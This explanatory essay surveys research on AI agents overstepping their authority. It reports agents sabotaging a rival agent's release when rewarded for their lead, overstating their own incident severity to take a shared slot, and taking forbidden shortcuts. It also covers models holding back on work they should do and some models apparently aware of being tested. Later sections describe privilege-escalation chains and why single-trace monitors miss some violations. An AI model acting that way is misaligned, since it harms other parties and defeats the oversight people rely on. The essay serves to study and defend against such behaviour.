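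In the 2,034 runs where agents asked a question before any overreach, they went on to overreach in 99, or about 5%. This figure makes asking look more effective than it is, because an agent that oversteps with its first action never has the chance to ask beforehand. The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It always answered, and it was instructed to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. Real users of Claude Code, by contrast, approved nearly every prompt.

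### Two agents competing for the same machines

Kanchi tested a narrower situation, in which one agent could gain by interfering with another. Two copies of the same model each prepare a software release on a shared pool of machines, which runs jobs in the order they arrive. Each agent has a written assignment that names its own release, but its account can cancel or restart either release. Kanchi calls it a crossing when an agent changes something that belongs to the other.

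The main experiment varies three factors with two settings each, which makes eight conditions. The agent's reward depends either on its own result or on its lead over the other agent. The harness either includes the action against the other agent in a list of possible moves or omits it, though the tool for it is always available. The prompt either states what that action would achieve or does not.

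The competitive reward is 50 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2, where *S*₁ is the agent's own score and *S*₂ is its rival's. If an agent is about to score 0 while its rival scores 100, its reward will be 0. If it wrecks the rival's release, both score 0 and its reward rises to 50, even though its own work still fails.

The table gives the number of runs with a crossing, out of 52 in each condition.

| Reward depends on | Action listed? | Effect stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
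|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result or lead | No | Yes or no | 0 in every condition | 0 in every condition | 0 in every condition |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead over rival | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Lead over rival | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent crossed in any of the 624 runs where the prompt did not list the action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in all 52 runs where the reward was competitive and the prompt listed the action and stated its effect. The agents had the same permissions in every condition, so permission alone cannot explain the differences. In 88% of the crossings on the release platform, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the rival in its written reasoning.

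Developers could probably make agents somewhat less likely to take unauthorized actions by not listing those actions. But the zero counts for unlisted actions don't prove that agents need a list to overstep. In an earlier, smaller test, GLM-5 took the unlisted action in one of ten runs, although Kanchi writes that no model did. Agents also found the misplaced GitHub token at Anthropic and the flaws in OpenAI's package store on their own while working on longer tasks.

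Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, crossed in none of 100 runs. Twenty of those runs did not list the action, and they are weak evidence of improvement because older models almost never crossed under that condition either. The fairest comparison is the test that listed the action with its effect, where each new model crossed in none of ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten. The difference is large, but ten runs without a crossing are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have been aware of the test.

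About 88% of the newer models' refusals cited harm or fairness to the other agent, and only about 28% mentioned that the resource belonged to someone else or lay outside the assignment. A model that refuses because of harm or unfairness may behave differently when taking a resource harms nobody at the time, such as when it copies an unused token or occupies idle GPUs. AuthorizationBench offers some evidence from other models, which overreached in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action caused direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not, a difference too small to rule out chance.

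### Priority gained by overstating an incident

Kanchi's other setting is a queue of security incidents. Two agents each have one incident to resolve by a deadline, and both need the same escalation slot to do it. The slot goes to the more severe incident, so raising one incident's severity can take the slot away from the other. Both agents can finish with time to spare if they take turns according to the true severities.

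An agent can move its incident ahead of another agent's in the queue in two ways. It can lower the severity of the other agent's incident or remove that incident from the queue, both of which go beyond its assignment. Or it can raise the severity of its own incident above the level the facts support. Setting that severity is part of its assignment, so only the false value is wrong.

Kanchi tried two defences. One is a fixed rule that refuses any action on something assigned to another agent. The other is a small model that checks each proposed call against the assignments and allows or denies it. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on something assigned to the other agent in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in three. Neither defence let any of these actions through. The other agent's missed deadlines fell from 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 with DeepSeek to at most one,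 and under the fixed rule both agents finished their work in every run.

But agents still overstated the severity of their own incidents. Kanchi reports five such cases in the defended runs, and in one of them the other agent lost the slot and missed its deadline. Neither defence detected the false severities, because both check whose resource a call names, and these calls named the agent's own.

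There were only five cases, and the schedule had enough slack that the other agent could usually still finish. The method still matters because many systems allocate scarce resources based on what applicants say. If a job scheduler favours jobs marked urgent, an agent can get more computing power by marking all of its own jobs urgent, without changing anyone else's. Detecting this requires independent evidence of how urgent each job is. Kanchi's simulation recorded the correct severity, but how a real monitor could obtain it without trusting the agent remains an open problem.

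### Narrower permissions for each task

One way to limit overreach is to narrow an agent's permissions to match its assignment. Kanchi considers this "not achievable at scale" because assignments change far faster than access policies. Yet Kanchi's own fixed rule came close by checking a record of who was responsible for what and refusing any action outside those responsibilities, with no extra model calls. Keeping such a record complete and current in a real organisation is harder, and Kanchi acknowledges that the test used a deliberately clean one.

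*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolates the effect of task-level permissions. Five small models worked on file, calendar, mail and payment tasks while reading text containing malicious instructions. The experiment submitted each model request unchanged under a broad credential and under three kinds of credential limited to the task. The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The broad credential allowed 1,649 of them, and the limited credentials allowed none. The limited credentials did not block any requests that the task allowed.

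The zero result is almost automatic because the limited credentials reject the same actions that the experiment counts as violations. The experiment shows that enforcement works once somebody has written the correct limits. Hagverdiyev wrote them by hand for 128 scenarios, work that Kanchi thinks no organisation can sustain.

The best reply to Kanchi is to have software derive the limits. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's request itself serves as the permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's own language model translates the request into the payment Chase should expect, and Citi reports the balance in a signed message the agent cannot alter. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user to approve a payment of $101 or a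 payment to anyone else. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. The permission ends with the task, so an agent has no leftover rights to accumulate.

Surapani and colleagues object that deriving permissions with a model is circular, because the model being controlled ends up writing its own rules. This is a serious problem for designs in which the agent drafts its own permissions, but less so for PAuth, where each service does the translation separately and does not trust the agent. Surapani and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by using approved templates for common types of task, or a proposed set of permissions that the user can narrow or reject.

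A larger problem is that Sharma and colleagues assume the request is unambiguous. A request like "speed up the report" can't be turned into one expected call the way "Pay a quarter of my balance" can. Many AuthorizationBench tasks depend on this kind of vagueness. Given a vague request, a service must either guess the limits or ask the user, and frequent questions bring back the approval habits that task-level permissions were supposed to replace.

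Tighter limits also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 computing tasks under progressively stricter controls on network access, files and administrator rights. Under the strictest controls, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. These were general restrictions that made seven of the tasks impossible, so permissions fitted to each task should have smaller effects on success and costs. But a limit that is slightly too tight leaves an agent stuck, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that stuck agents take more forbidden shortcuts.

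For software development, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends basing an agent's permissions on the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failed test could not also change the system that releases the software. It also recommends having a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so that the agent has no lasting secrets of its own. Nobody has yet tested how well such controls work in software repositories, where legitimate documentation is full of commands that an agent may need to run.

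### Training agents to respect the assignment

The case for training agents starts with behavior that permissions can't control. For example, an agent that sets the severity of its own incident needs permission to do so. No access rule can make it report the severity honestly, but an agent that took its assignment seriously would.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than each task needs. They scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reading secrets and leaving lasting effects. For each kind, the excess was how far the highest score in a run rose above the level the task needed. Training rewarded the model for completing tasks and penalised the excess. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%,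 and the model completed more tasks.

The improvement barely carried over to an outside benchmark, where the model chose needlessly powerful tools in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% after. A further round of training, with half of its 400 tasks modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.1%. Tu and Tu recommend such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, because it can't guarantee anything.

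Their measure can miss access that accumulates through repetition, because it takes the highest score in a run instead of adding the scores up. If a task calls for one lasting token, an agent that creates thirty similar ones can have the same excess score of zero as an agent that creates one.

Kanchi takes a position between the two camps and thinks agents should respect their assignments even when nothing stops them from going further. But restraint varies among the newer models, and they mostly hold back for reasons other than respect for the assignment, so something outside the model must also enforce it.

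Clearer instructions can reduce overreach. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. It overreached in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. But a written assignment doesn't always prevent overreach. Kanchi's agents had one too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still went beyond its assignment in all 52 runs where doing so was rewarded and the prompt mentioned the reward. Kanchi's document recorded who was responsible for what, which may restrain a model less than a direct statement of what it may do.

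An agent can ask when its instructions leave a gap, but two studies differ on how much this reduces overreach. Qu and colleagues found overreach in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference, with overreach in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands and nearly 20% in the other two harnesses they tested. The benefit may therefore depend on the task and on how a developer configures the harness.

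Agents that stop to ask can also hold back from actions they should take. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, and three students judged whether an agent should act or hold back in each. Where most of the students would have acted, the models held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of cases, though the rate is probably lower for routine work than for these borderline scenarios. Where most of the students would have held back, the models acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of cases. Training a model simply to ask more often would reduce unwarranted actions, but it might also make the model hold back more often when it should act.

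It also isn't obvious what standard the training should aim for. All three students agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. They were also more permissive than the models about unrequested actions. In one scenario, a user asks only for a review of calendar conflicts and the agent proposes to move a meeting. In the twelve scenarios of this kind, the models nearly always held back, while most of the students would have let the agent go ahead in eight.

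Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action in the same scenario. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped to ask 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a developer who tests an agent's restraint by questioning it may overestimate how restrained it will be when acting.

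Explicit rules removed most of these difficulties. Three of the models applied written policies with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. A manager who adds "use at most 12 GPUs and delete any tokens afterwards" to the request for a faster report would leave the agent much less to guess. But such a rule covers only what its author thought of, as Claude Haiku's false tip to the police showed.

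## Measuring what an agent can reach by any route

AuthorizationBench and Kanchi's experiments measured what agents do when a forbidden action is available. An organisation can also assess what an agent could do if it used every route the system leaves open. It can try to do this before the agent has run, and a reassuring result would hold even for a model that ignored its assignment. But an agent can use some rights to obtain others, so a list of the rights it holds today may be a poor guide to what it could hold after ten more permitted steps.

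### The access matrix

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when many people shared one computer. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented a system's rights as an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, then lets Joe run the first and read the second:

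| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Each command that changes the matrix first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The command that gave Joe access to Data first tested whether Sam owned the file. A command works much like a permission check on an agent.

Harrison and colleagues call a starting matrix "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right in a cell that lacked it. A right counts as leaked even if the same command deletes it immediately, because a program may have copied the data in the meantime. Likewise, an agent that holds a database password for one minute may copy the data before it loses access.

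Almost every useful system leaks rights in this sense, because owners are supposed to share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest that, before checking for leaks, one remove the subjects trusted not to pass the right on. The answer then depends on who counts as trustworthy, and it isn't obvious that a user who approves nearly every request should count.

Their main result is that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every system and every starting matrix. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and the symbol in that cell appears as a right the subject has over itself. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine reaches unused tape, the command creates a new subject. A particular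 right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state. An algorithm that decided safety for every protection system could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The proof relies on commands that create new subjects, and agents also create subjects when they start helpers or open accounts. Without such commands, the matrix has a fixed size, and an algorithm can in principle check every possible matrix. But three kinds of right, five subjects and ten objects already allow 2¹⁵⁰ matrices, or about 10⁴⁵. Harrison and colleagues showed that even this restricted problem probably takes exponential time to solve in general.

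The result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where every command makes a single change. They considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about how hard this special case is to decide.

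### Rights passed along a chain

Researchers responded by looking for models with fixed rules that were simple enough to analyse. The take-grant model represents a system as a graph, with points for subjects and objects and arrows for rights. A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds. A subject can also create new points and give up its own rights.

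Suppose the reporting agent has the take right over the job scheduler. The scheduler has the take right over a backup service, which has the take right over an administrator's account, and that account can read the payroll records. The agent can reach the records in three steps:

1. It takes the scheduler's take right over the backup service.
2. It takes the backup service's take right over the administrator's account.
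3. It takes the account's right to read the payroll records.

Every step follows the rules, and only the last one involves payroll. Someone who reviewed the agent's own rights at the start would see only one arrow, to the scheduler. In real systems, a take right may just be the ability to read a file that contains a credential. In Irregular's simulation, the backup agent obtained the administrator's rights in one such step, by reading a script.

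Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a test for this model whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. The test is fast because it only has to look for certain connections. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes "islands" of subjects linked to one another by take or grant arrows. Every member of an island can obtain any right that another member holds.

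If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass between them whichever way the arrow points. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives an example in which *a* can grant rights to *c* but cannot take any from it. To obtain a right that *c* holds, *a* creates a new object and gives *c* the grant right over it. Then *c* puts a copy of the wanted right in the object, and *a* takes it out. OpenAI's agents used the package store similarly, leaving credentials there for one another.

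Snyder also defines theft, in which a subject gains a right that no original holder grants. A holder may still help in other ways, for instance after being tricked. The misplaced GitHub token at Anthropic fits this definition because its owner never gave the agent anything. Snyder's measure of "conspiracy" is the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach a new holder. That number is one in the payroll example, because the agent performs all three steps, and two in the exchange between *a* and *c*.

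The model is easy to analyse because it leaves out much of what matters in practice. A take right lets its holder copy any right the other party has, and no rule can require a person's approval. Information can also spread without any transfer of rights, as when somebody shows a colleague a confidential document, and Bishop adds separate rules for this. Bishop also distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which must both have a safe model and implement it correctly. The second condition is a serious obstacle for agent software, because what a permission mode allows may not match its name.

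### From rights to outcomes

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the software itself. It lists outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and examines which groups of principals could bring each one about. A principal may be a person who approves requests, the agent that carries them out or a second model that reviews them. A "minimal sufficient coalition" is a group that can achieve the outcome but would fail if any member dropped out. It resembles Snyder's conspiracy, but also includes people whose approval the system requires.

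The paper's example is a bank that wants to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can compensate the client. If the bank gives the handler direct access, the handler alone is a coalition that can do so. If a payment reviewer must also approve, the only minimal coalition is the handler and the reviewer together.

The third arrangement applies separation of duty, an established security principle that a sensitive task should require several people. Most research on it has concerned how to design such requirements. Chen and colleagues instead use three scores to work out how many participants an existing system actually requires.

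**System authority** is the share of listed outcomes that the system can achieve at all. If the list has *n* outcomes and at least one coalition exists for *r* of them, then

*v* = *r*/*n*.

**Authority separation** is the average number of principals required. If *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*, then

*m̄* = (1/*r*) Σ *m*(*x*), summed over the *r* achievable outcomes.

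**Principal authority** measures how much one participant can do. If *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest coalition for *x* that includes principal *p*, then

*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*), summed over all *n* outcomes.

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, ½ for one that takes two participants, ⅓ for one that takes three, and 0 for one it can't contribute to.

Take Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the mode that asks the user for approval. The main agent, which Chen and colleagues call the assistant, can achieve 318 of 599 outcomes alone. Another 279 require the assistant and the user, and two are out of reach. The assistant's principal authority is therefore

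(318 + 279/2)/599 = 457.5/599 ≈ 0.764.

The user, who can achieve nothing alone, scores (279/2)/599, or about 0.233.

### What the permission modes change

The 599 outcomes range from changing files and managing accounts to deploying software and sending messages. Chen and colleagues assessed them for 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers read the source code to find the available routes and carried out the operations in closed test environments. The table shows ten of the configurations.

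| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Achievable by one principal | System authority | Authority separation | Assistant's principal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
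| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 0.922 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 0.922 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 0.922 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 0.922 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 0.127 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 available in the approval modes. The larger change is that the assistant can achieve every outcome alone, compared with 53% in those modes. Turning on Full Access therefore mostly removes the reviewer from things the system could already do.

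OpenCode has a Build mode for ordinary work and a Plan mode that bars the main agent from most uses of the file-editing tool. In both modes, the agent can achieve the same 537 outcomes without the user. Plan mode still lets the agent run general commands, which can also change files. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command tool, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. An administrator could not predict this difference from the name "Plan" alone.

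Counting an agent's tools is also a poor way to estimate its authority. In all three products, a few general-purpose tools account for a large share of the outcomes, because an agent that can run commands can use almost any program installed on the machine.

In Gemini, a second model can review actions before they run. Turning this on leaves the 552 outcomes achievable but adds a required participant to nearly all of them. Codex can also use a reviewing model in place of the user, but that model can achieve 134 outcomes without the assistant. Its score is therefore (279/2 + 134)/599, or about 0.457, roughly twice the user's. It is labeled read-only in its settings, but the restriction applies to files, and the model can still change some other things, such as a database transaction that is already open.

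### Why a helper may copy authority instead of dividing it

Whether a second agent acts as a check on the first depends on what the second agent may do. Suppose agent A can issue refunds alone. If a company adds agent B with the same rights, either can issue a refund without the other, and each scores 1 for that outcome. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. If the company instead requires reviewer R to approve A's refunds, A and R must act together and each scores ½, which is authority separation.

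Helpers that Codex starts are a case of replication. Each helper inherits the main assistant's permissions and approval settings, and its requests go to the same reviewer without needing the main assistant's consent. In the approval modes, each helper therefore scores 0.764, the same as the main assistant, whose score doesn't change. With nine helpers, ten agents can each achieve the same 318 outcomes alone. System authority and authority separation also stay the same, because the system can do nothing new and no outcome requires more participants.

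A helper's name may not show how much authority it has. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, yet it can achieve all 537 outcomes that the main agent can. Gemini's helpers vary more. Generalist matches the main assistant in every mode that allows commands, while Investigator scores 0.115 without model review because it can only read and search, and a help assistant scores zero.

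Replication matters for aggregate acquisition because copies can act at the same time and may continue after an operator stops the original. An agent that lacks a permission can also configure and launch another agent that has it, as Reid and colleagues describe. OpenCode allows a mild form of this, since an agent in Plan mode can start a helper that is allowed to use the file-editing tool. The helper adds nothing to the 537 outcomes only because the first agent could already change files by other means.

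Several proposals would make authority shrink as agents pass work on. *DelegateGuard* (2026) turns the user's request into a grant listing permitted purposes, operations and destinations. A helper's grant can be narrower than its parent's but never broader, and software outside the model enforces this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also suggests separate permissions to control which rights an agent may pass on. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) treats rights that pass silently through shared credentials as a violation of least privilege, the principle that each participant should have only the access it needs.

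Such rules would stop a helper from having more rights than its parent, but they don't by themselves prevent replication, because a helper can have an exact copy of its parent's rights without exceeding them. *DelegateGuard* also limits how many times agents can pass a task on, but an agent can still start many helpers at the first step. Copies can also make access harder to withdraw. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access after one delegation ends if another independent authorisation remains valid. This protects legitimate work, but an operator has to find every authorisation to remove the agent's access.

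The same survey describes a way to break chains like the one in the payroll example. In MiniScope, an intermediary keeps the credentials and makes requests for the agent, so the agent never has credentials it could reuse or leave for others. However, the agent can still do anything the intermediary allows.

### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues avoid the undecidability problem by restricting the question to a fixed list of outcomes in known software. They also prove that a finite set of system states is enough to calculate the scores exactly, even if agents can start unlimited helpers. The proof gives no general procedure for finding that set, so it does not conflict with the 1976 result. The researchers had to look for the routes themselves. If they missed any, the true system authority could be higher and the true number of required participants lower. They examined versions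 of the software from August 2026, and later releases may score differently.

Every outcome has equal weight, so the scores depend heavily on which outcomes are listed. Text processing accounts for 28 outcomes, including reversing the characters in a line, while authentication and access grants account for only eight. An agent that lost all eight would lose little more than 1% of the available score, although a security team may worry about these most. Chen and colleagues note that users can assign their own weights, but those weights would need justification.

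Each outcome also has a fixed starting point, including the credentials already available. The method can record that an agent can read a credentials file, but it doesn't add the new credential to the agent's holdings and recalculate. This is a significant gap for studying acquisition, because one gain can lead to another. In the PyPI incident, for example, each gain gave the agent the means to obtain the next. Harrison and colleagues' question and the take-grant model both cover such sequences, but Chen and colleagues gave up that generality to get usable measurements of real products.

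The scores measure what is possible, not what is likely. For example, they would have been the same in all of Kanchi's conditions, although the agents behaved very differently across them. The scores also don't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves every request without reading it still counts as a second participant. And because the scores measure only technical permission, they can't show how much of an agent's authority its assignment calls for.

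The score also ignores quantity. The listed outcomes include starting a particular cloud computer and committing a particular order, and each counts once, whether the agent could do it one time or a thousand times. The reporting agent would therefore get the same score with 40 GPUs as with four, and a limit on its total spending would change the score only if it blocked a listed outcome completely.

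Adding an outcome such as "hold 40 GPUs at once" would help, but the scores could be misleading. If each agent again has a cap of 8 GPUs, the smallest coalition has five members, which suggests strong separation of duty even if one agent can start the other four without anyone independent agreeing. The method normally counts starting a helper as preparation, so the score would not show that one agent had assembled the whole coalition. A measure of aggregate acquisition would have to treat an agent and the helpers it can start on its own as a single participant.

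## Why approving every step does not approve the whole

Before an agent starts work, the scores of Chen and colleagues describe what it could achieve. A monitor that follows the agent during a run only needs to recognise a step that would break a rule and stop the agent from taking it. This is easier in one respect, because the monitor doesn't need to predict whether any sequence of steps could ever give the agent a certain right, a question that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable in general. Whether the monitor can recognise and stop a rule-breaking step depends on the kind of rule and on what the monitor has stored about earlier steps.

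Pandey and colleagues distinguish between a local check, which allows or blocks one proposed action given the current state of the system, and a global policy, which describes what the user authorised for the task as a whole. They use the term "compositional authorization failure" for a trace that violates the global policy even though every action in it passes the local check. The term also covers a group of traces that each pass every local check and violate the policy only when taken together.

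If the manager in the earlier example had set a limit of 12 GPUs at once, the reporting agent's ten approved jobs would together have violated it. Without a stated limit, the jobs don't violate anything.

The global policy that Pandey and colleagues study has five parts:

- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that the task's purpose allows it to use.
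- **Provenance:** outputs do not draw on forbidden sources.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and in total.
- **Delegation:** an agent uses authority that someone passed to it only after a fresh check that it still applies.

A single trace can violate any of these except the purpose rule, which takes at least two.

### Rules that a single trace can break

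*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must not write to the network after reading a file. This rule is a safety property, a term from the theory of programs that is unrelated to the "safe" access matrix of Harrison and colleagues. Every violation of a safety property contains a "bad thing" that an observer can detect after a finite number of steps and that no later event can undo. Here the bad thing is a file read followed by a network write, so the trace up to the write proves the violation.

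*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way.

That class is larger than it may seem, because a monitor can carry information from one step to the next. Schneider represents such a monitor as a security automaton, which has states and rules for moving between them. In the file example, it has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where the program may send messages. Reading a file moves it to the second, where no rule allows sending messages, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one.

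A check that treats each call separately cannot enforce this rule, because the same request to send a message is allowed in one state and forbidden in the other. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes ordinary access control as a special case in which the rule ignores the agent's earlier steps. The general rule takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that history-based access rules are among those that Schneider showed monitors can enforce.

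### A rule that takes two traces to break

A hyperproperty is a rule about the set of all runs a system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider use response times to show how this differs from a rule about individual runs. An inspector can judge each run separately if the average response time in each must be under one second. But if the average over all runs must be under one second, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on the other runs.

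In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can read in the user's calendar why each slot is busy, but the reasons must not affect which times it offers.

Suppose a scheduling assistant has the same free slots in two runs. In the first, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, that busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Neither offer is objectionable on its own, because both slots are free. But the runs differ only in why the slot is busy, so the assistant's choice depends on information it was supposed to ignore. A colleague who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the offer of slot 11.

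To state the rule exactly, let *t* and *t*′ be any two traces the system can produce. Let low(*t*) be the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi(*t*) the private information available to the agent, and *D*(hi(*t*)) the part of it that the purpose allows the agent to use. Let α(obs(*t*)) be the parts of the disclosure that matter for the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. The rule requires that

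if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

In the calendar example, the two runs have the same request and free slots but different offers, which breaks the rule. Because two finite traces are enough to prove a violation, the rule is a "2-safety" hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider use "*k*-safety" for rules whose violations can always be proved with at most *k* finite traces.

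### Why monitors of single traces miss it

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which judges each trace separately and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the purpose rule. The proof is short:

1. Take any trace *t* and suppose a system can produce only that trace. The only comparison available is between *t* and itself, and a trace always makes the same disclosure as itself. The system therefore obeys the rule.
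2. An alarm on *t* would be a false alarm for that system.
3. The same argument applies to every trace, so a monitor with no false alarms can never raise an alarm at all.
4. The monitor therefore stays silent on both traces of a violating pair.

The argument does not depend on how the monitor reaches its verdicts, so it applies to a more capable model, or one that studies the complete record of a run, as much as to a simple program.

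The condition about false alarms matters because a monitor could otherwise catch every violation by blocking every offer once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. That would also block many acceptable offers. Pandey and colleagues list two other ways to detect violations: auditing the agent offline under varied circumstances, and comparing runs while the agent is in use.

A designer may also be able to prevent the problem instead of detecting it. If the assistant receives only the free and busy times, the reasons cannot influence its offers. The designer can also tighten the assignment until it leaves no choice. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, a single trace can reveal that it broke the rule by offering slot 11 while slot 10 was free. Both remedies make the assistant less useful when there is a good reason to choose a later slot.

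Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, turns the all-or-nothing result into a scale. It measures a monitor by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations it catches and the share of harmless runs it approves. For any monitor of single traces, balanced accuracy is at most

½ + ½ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the traces of a compliant system and those of a violating one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of traces. If it is zero, the traces look the same and no monitor can do better than a coin toss.

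Suppose a compliant assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of its runs, and a leaking one offers it in 80% of the runs where there is an interview. The distance is 0.3, so the limit is 65%. A monitor that flags every offer of slot 11 reaches this limit, since it catches 80% of the leaks and approves 50% of the harmless runs, an average of 65%. Monitoring single traces can therefore still provide weak evidence, if someone accepts the false alarms.

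Carrying out a second run works better than reasoning about one. Xu tested language models on a related problem, in which an answer to one customer might contain another customer's data. Models that had to imagine running the request again with the other customer's data changed, and then compare the two answers, scored 50.4%, which is chance. When Xu actually did the second run and gave the models a rule for comparing the answers, they averaged 90.0%.

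A real agent may also give different answers to identical requests by chance, so two differing runs do not prove that the hidden information had any influence. An auditor has to compare how often each answer occurs instead. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can settle whether the information had an influence with certainty for every possible agent. According to Xu, the number of runs needed to detect a difference of size ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². Detecting a difference of one percentage point therefore takes about a hundred times as many runs as detecting one of ten points.

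### Nine judges and a clean audit

Pandey and colleagues tested the theory on nine language models acting as judges. Eight came from large developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the ninth was a smaller model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Each judge decided on each step of the calendar case separately. The researchers used ten versions of the case and ran each three times, for 30 trials per judge.

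Eight of the nine judges never blocked a step. Kimi-K2.6 blocked at least one step in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 harmless trials, so it was probably just more cautious. In every trial, all nine blocked an action that openly forwarded data to an outsider, so they were not approving everything. When the same models received both runs of the calendar case together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

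The high scores on pairs are less informative than the low scores on single steps. Pandey and colleagues report no trials in which the judges received two harmless runs together, so a judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30. The researchers also did much of an auditor's work by supplying two runs that matched in everything except the hidden reason. A company might never find such a pair in its own records.

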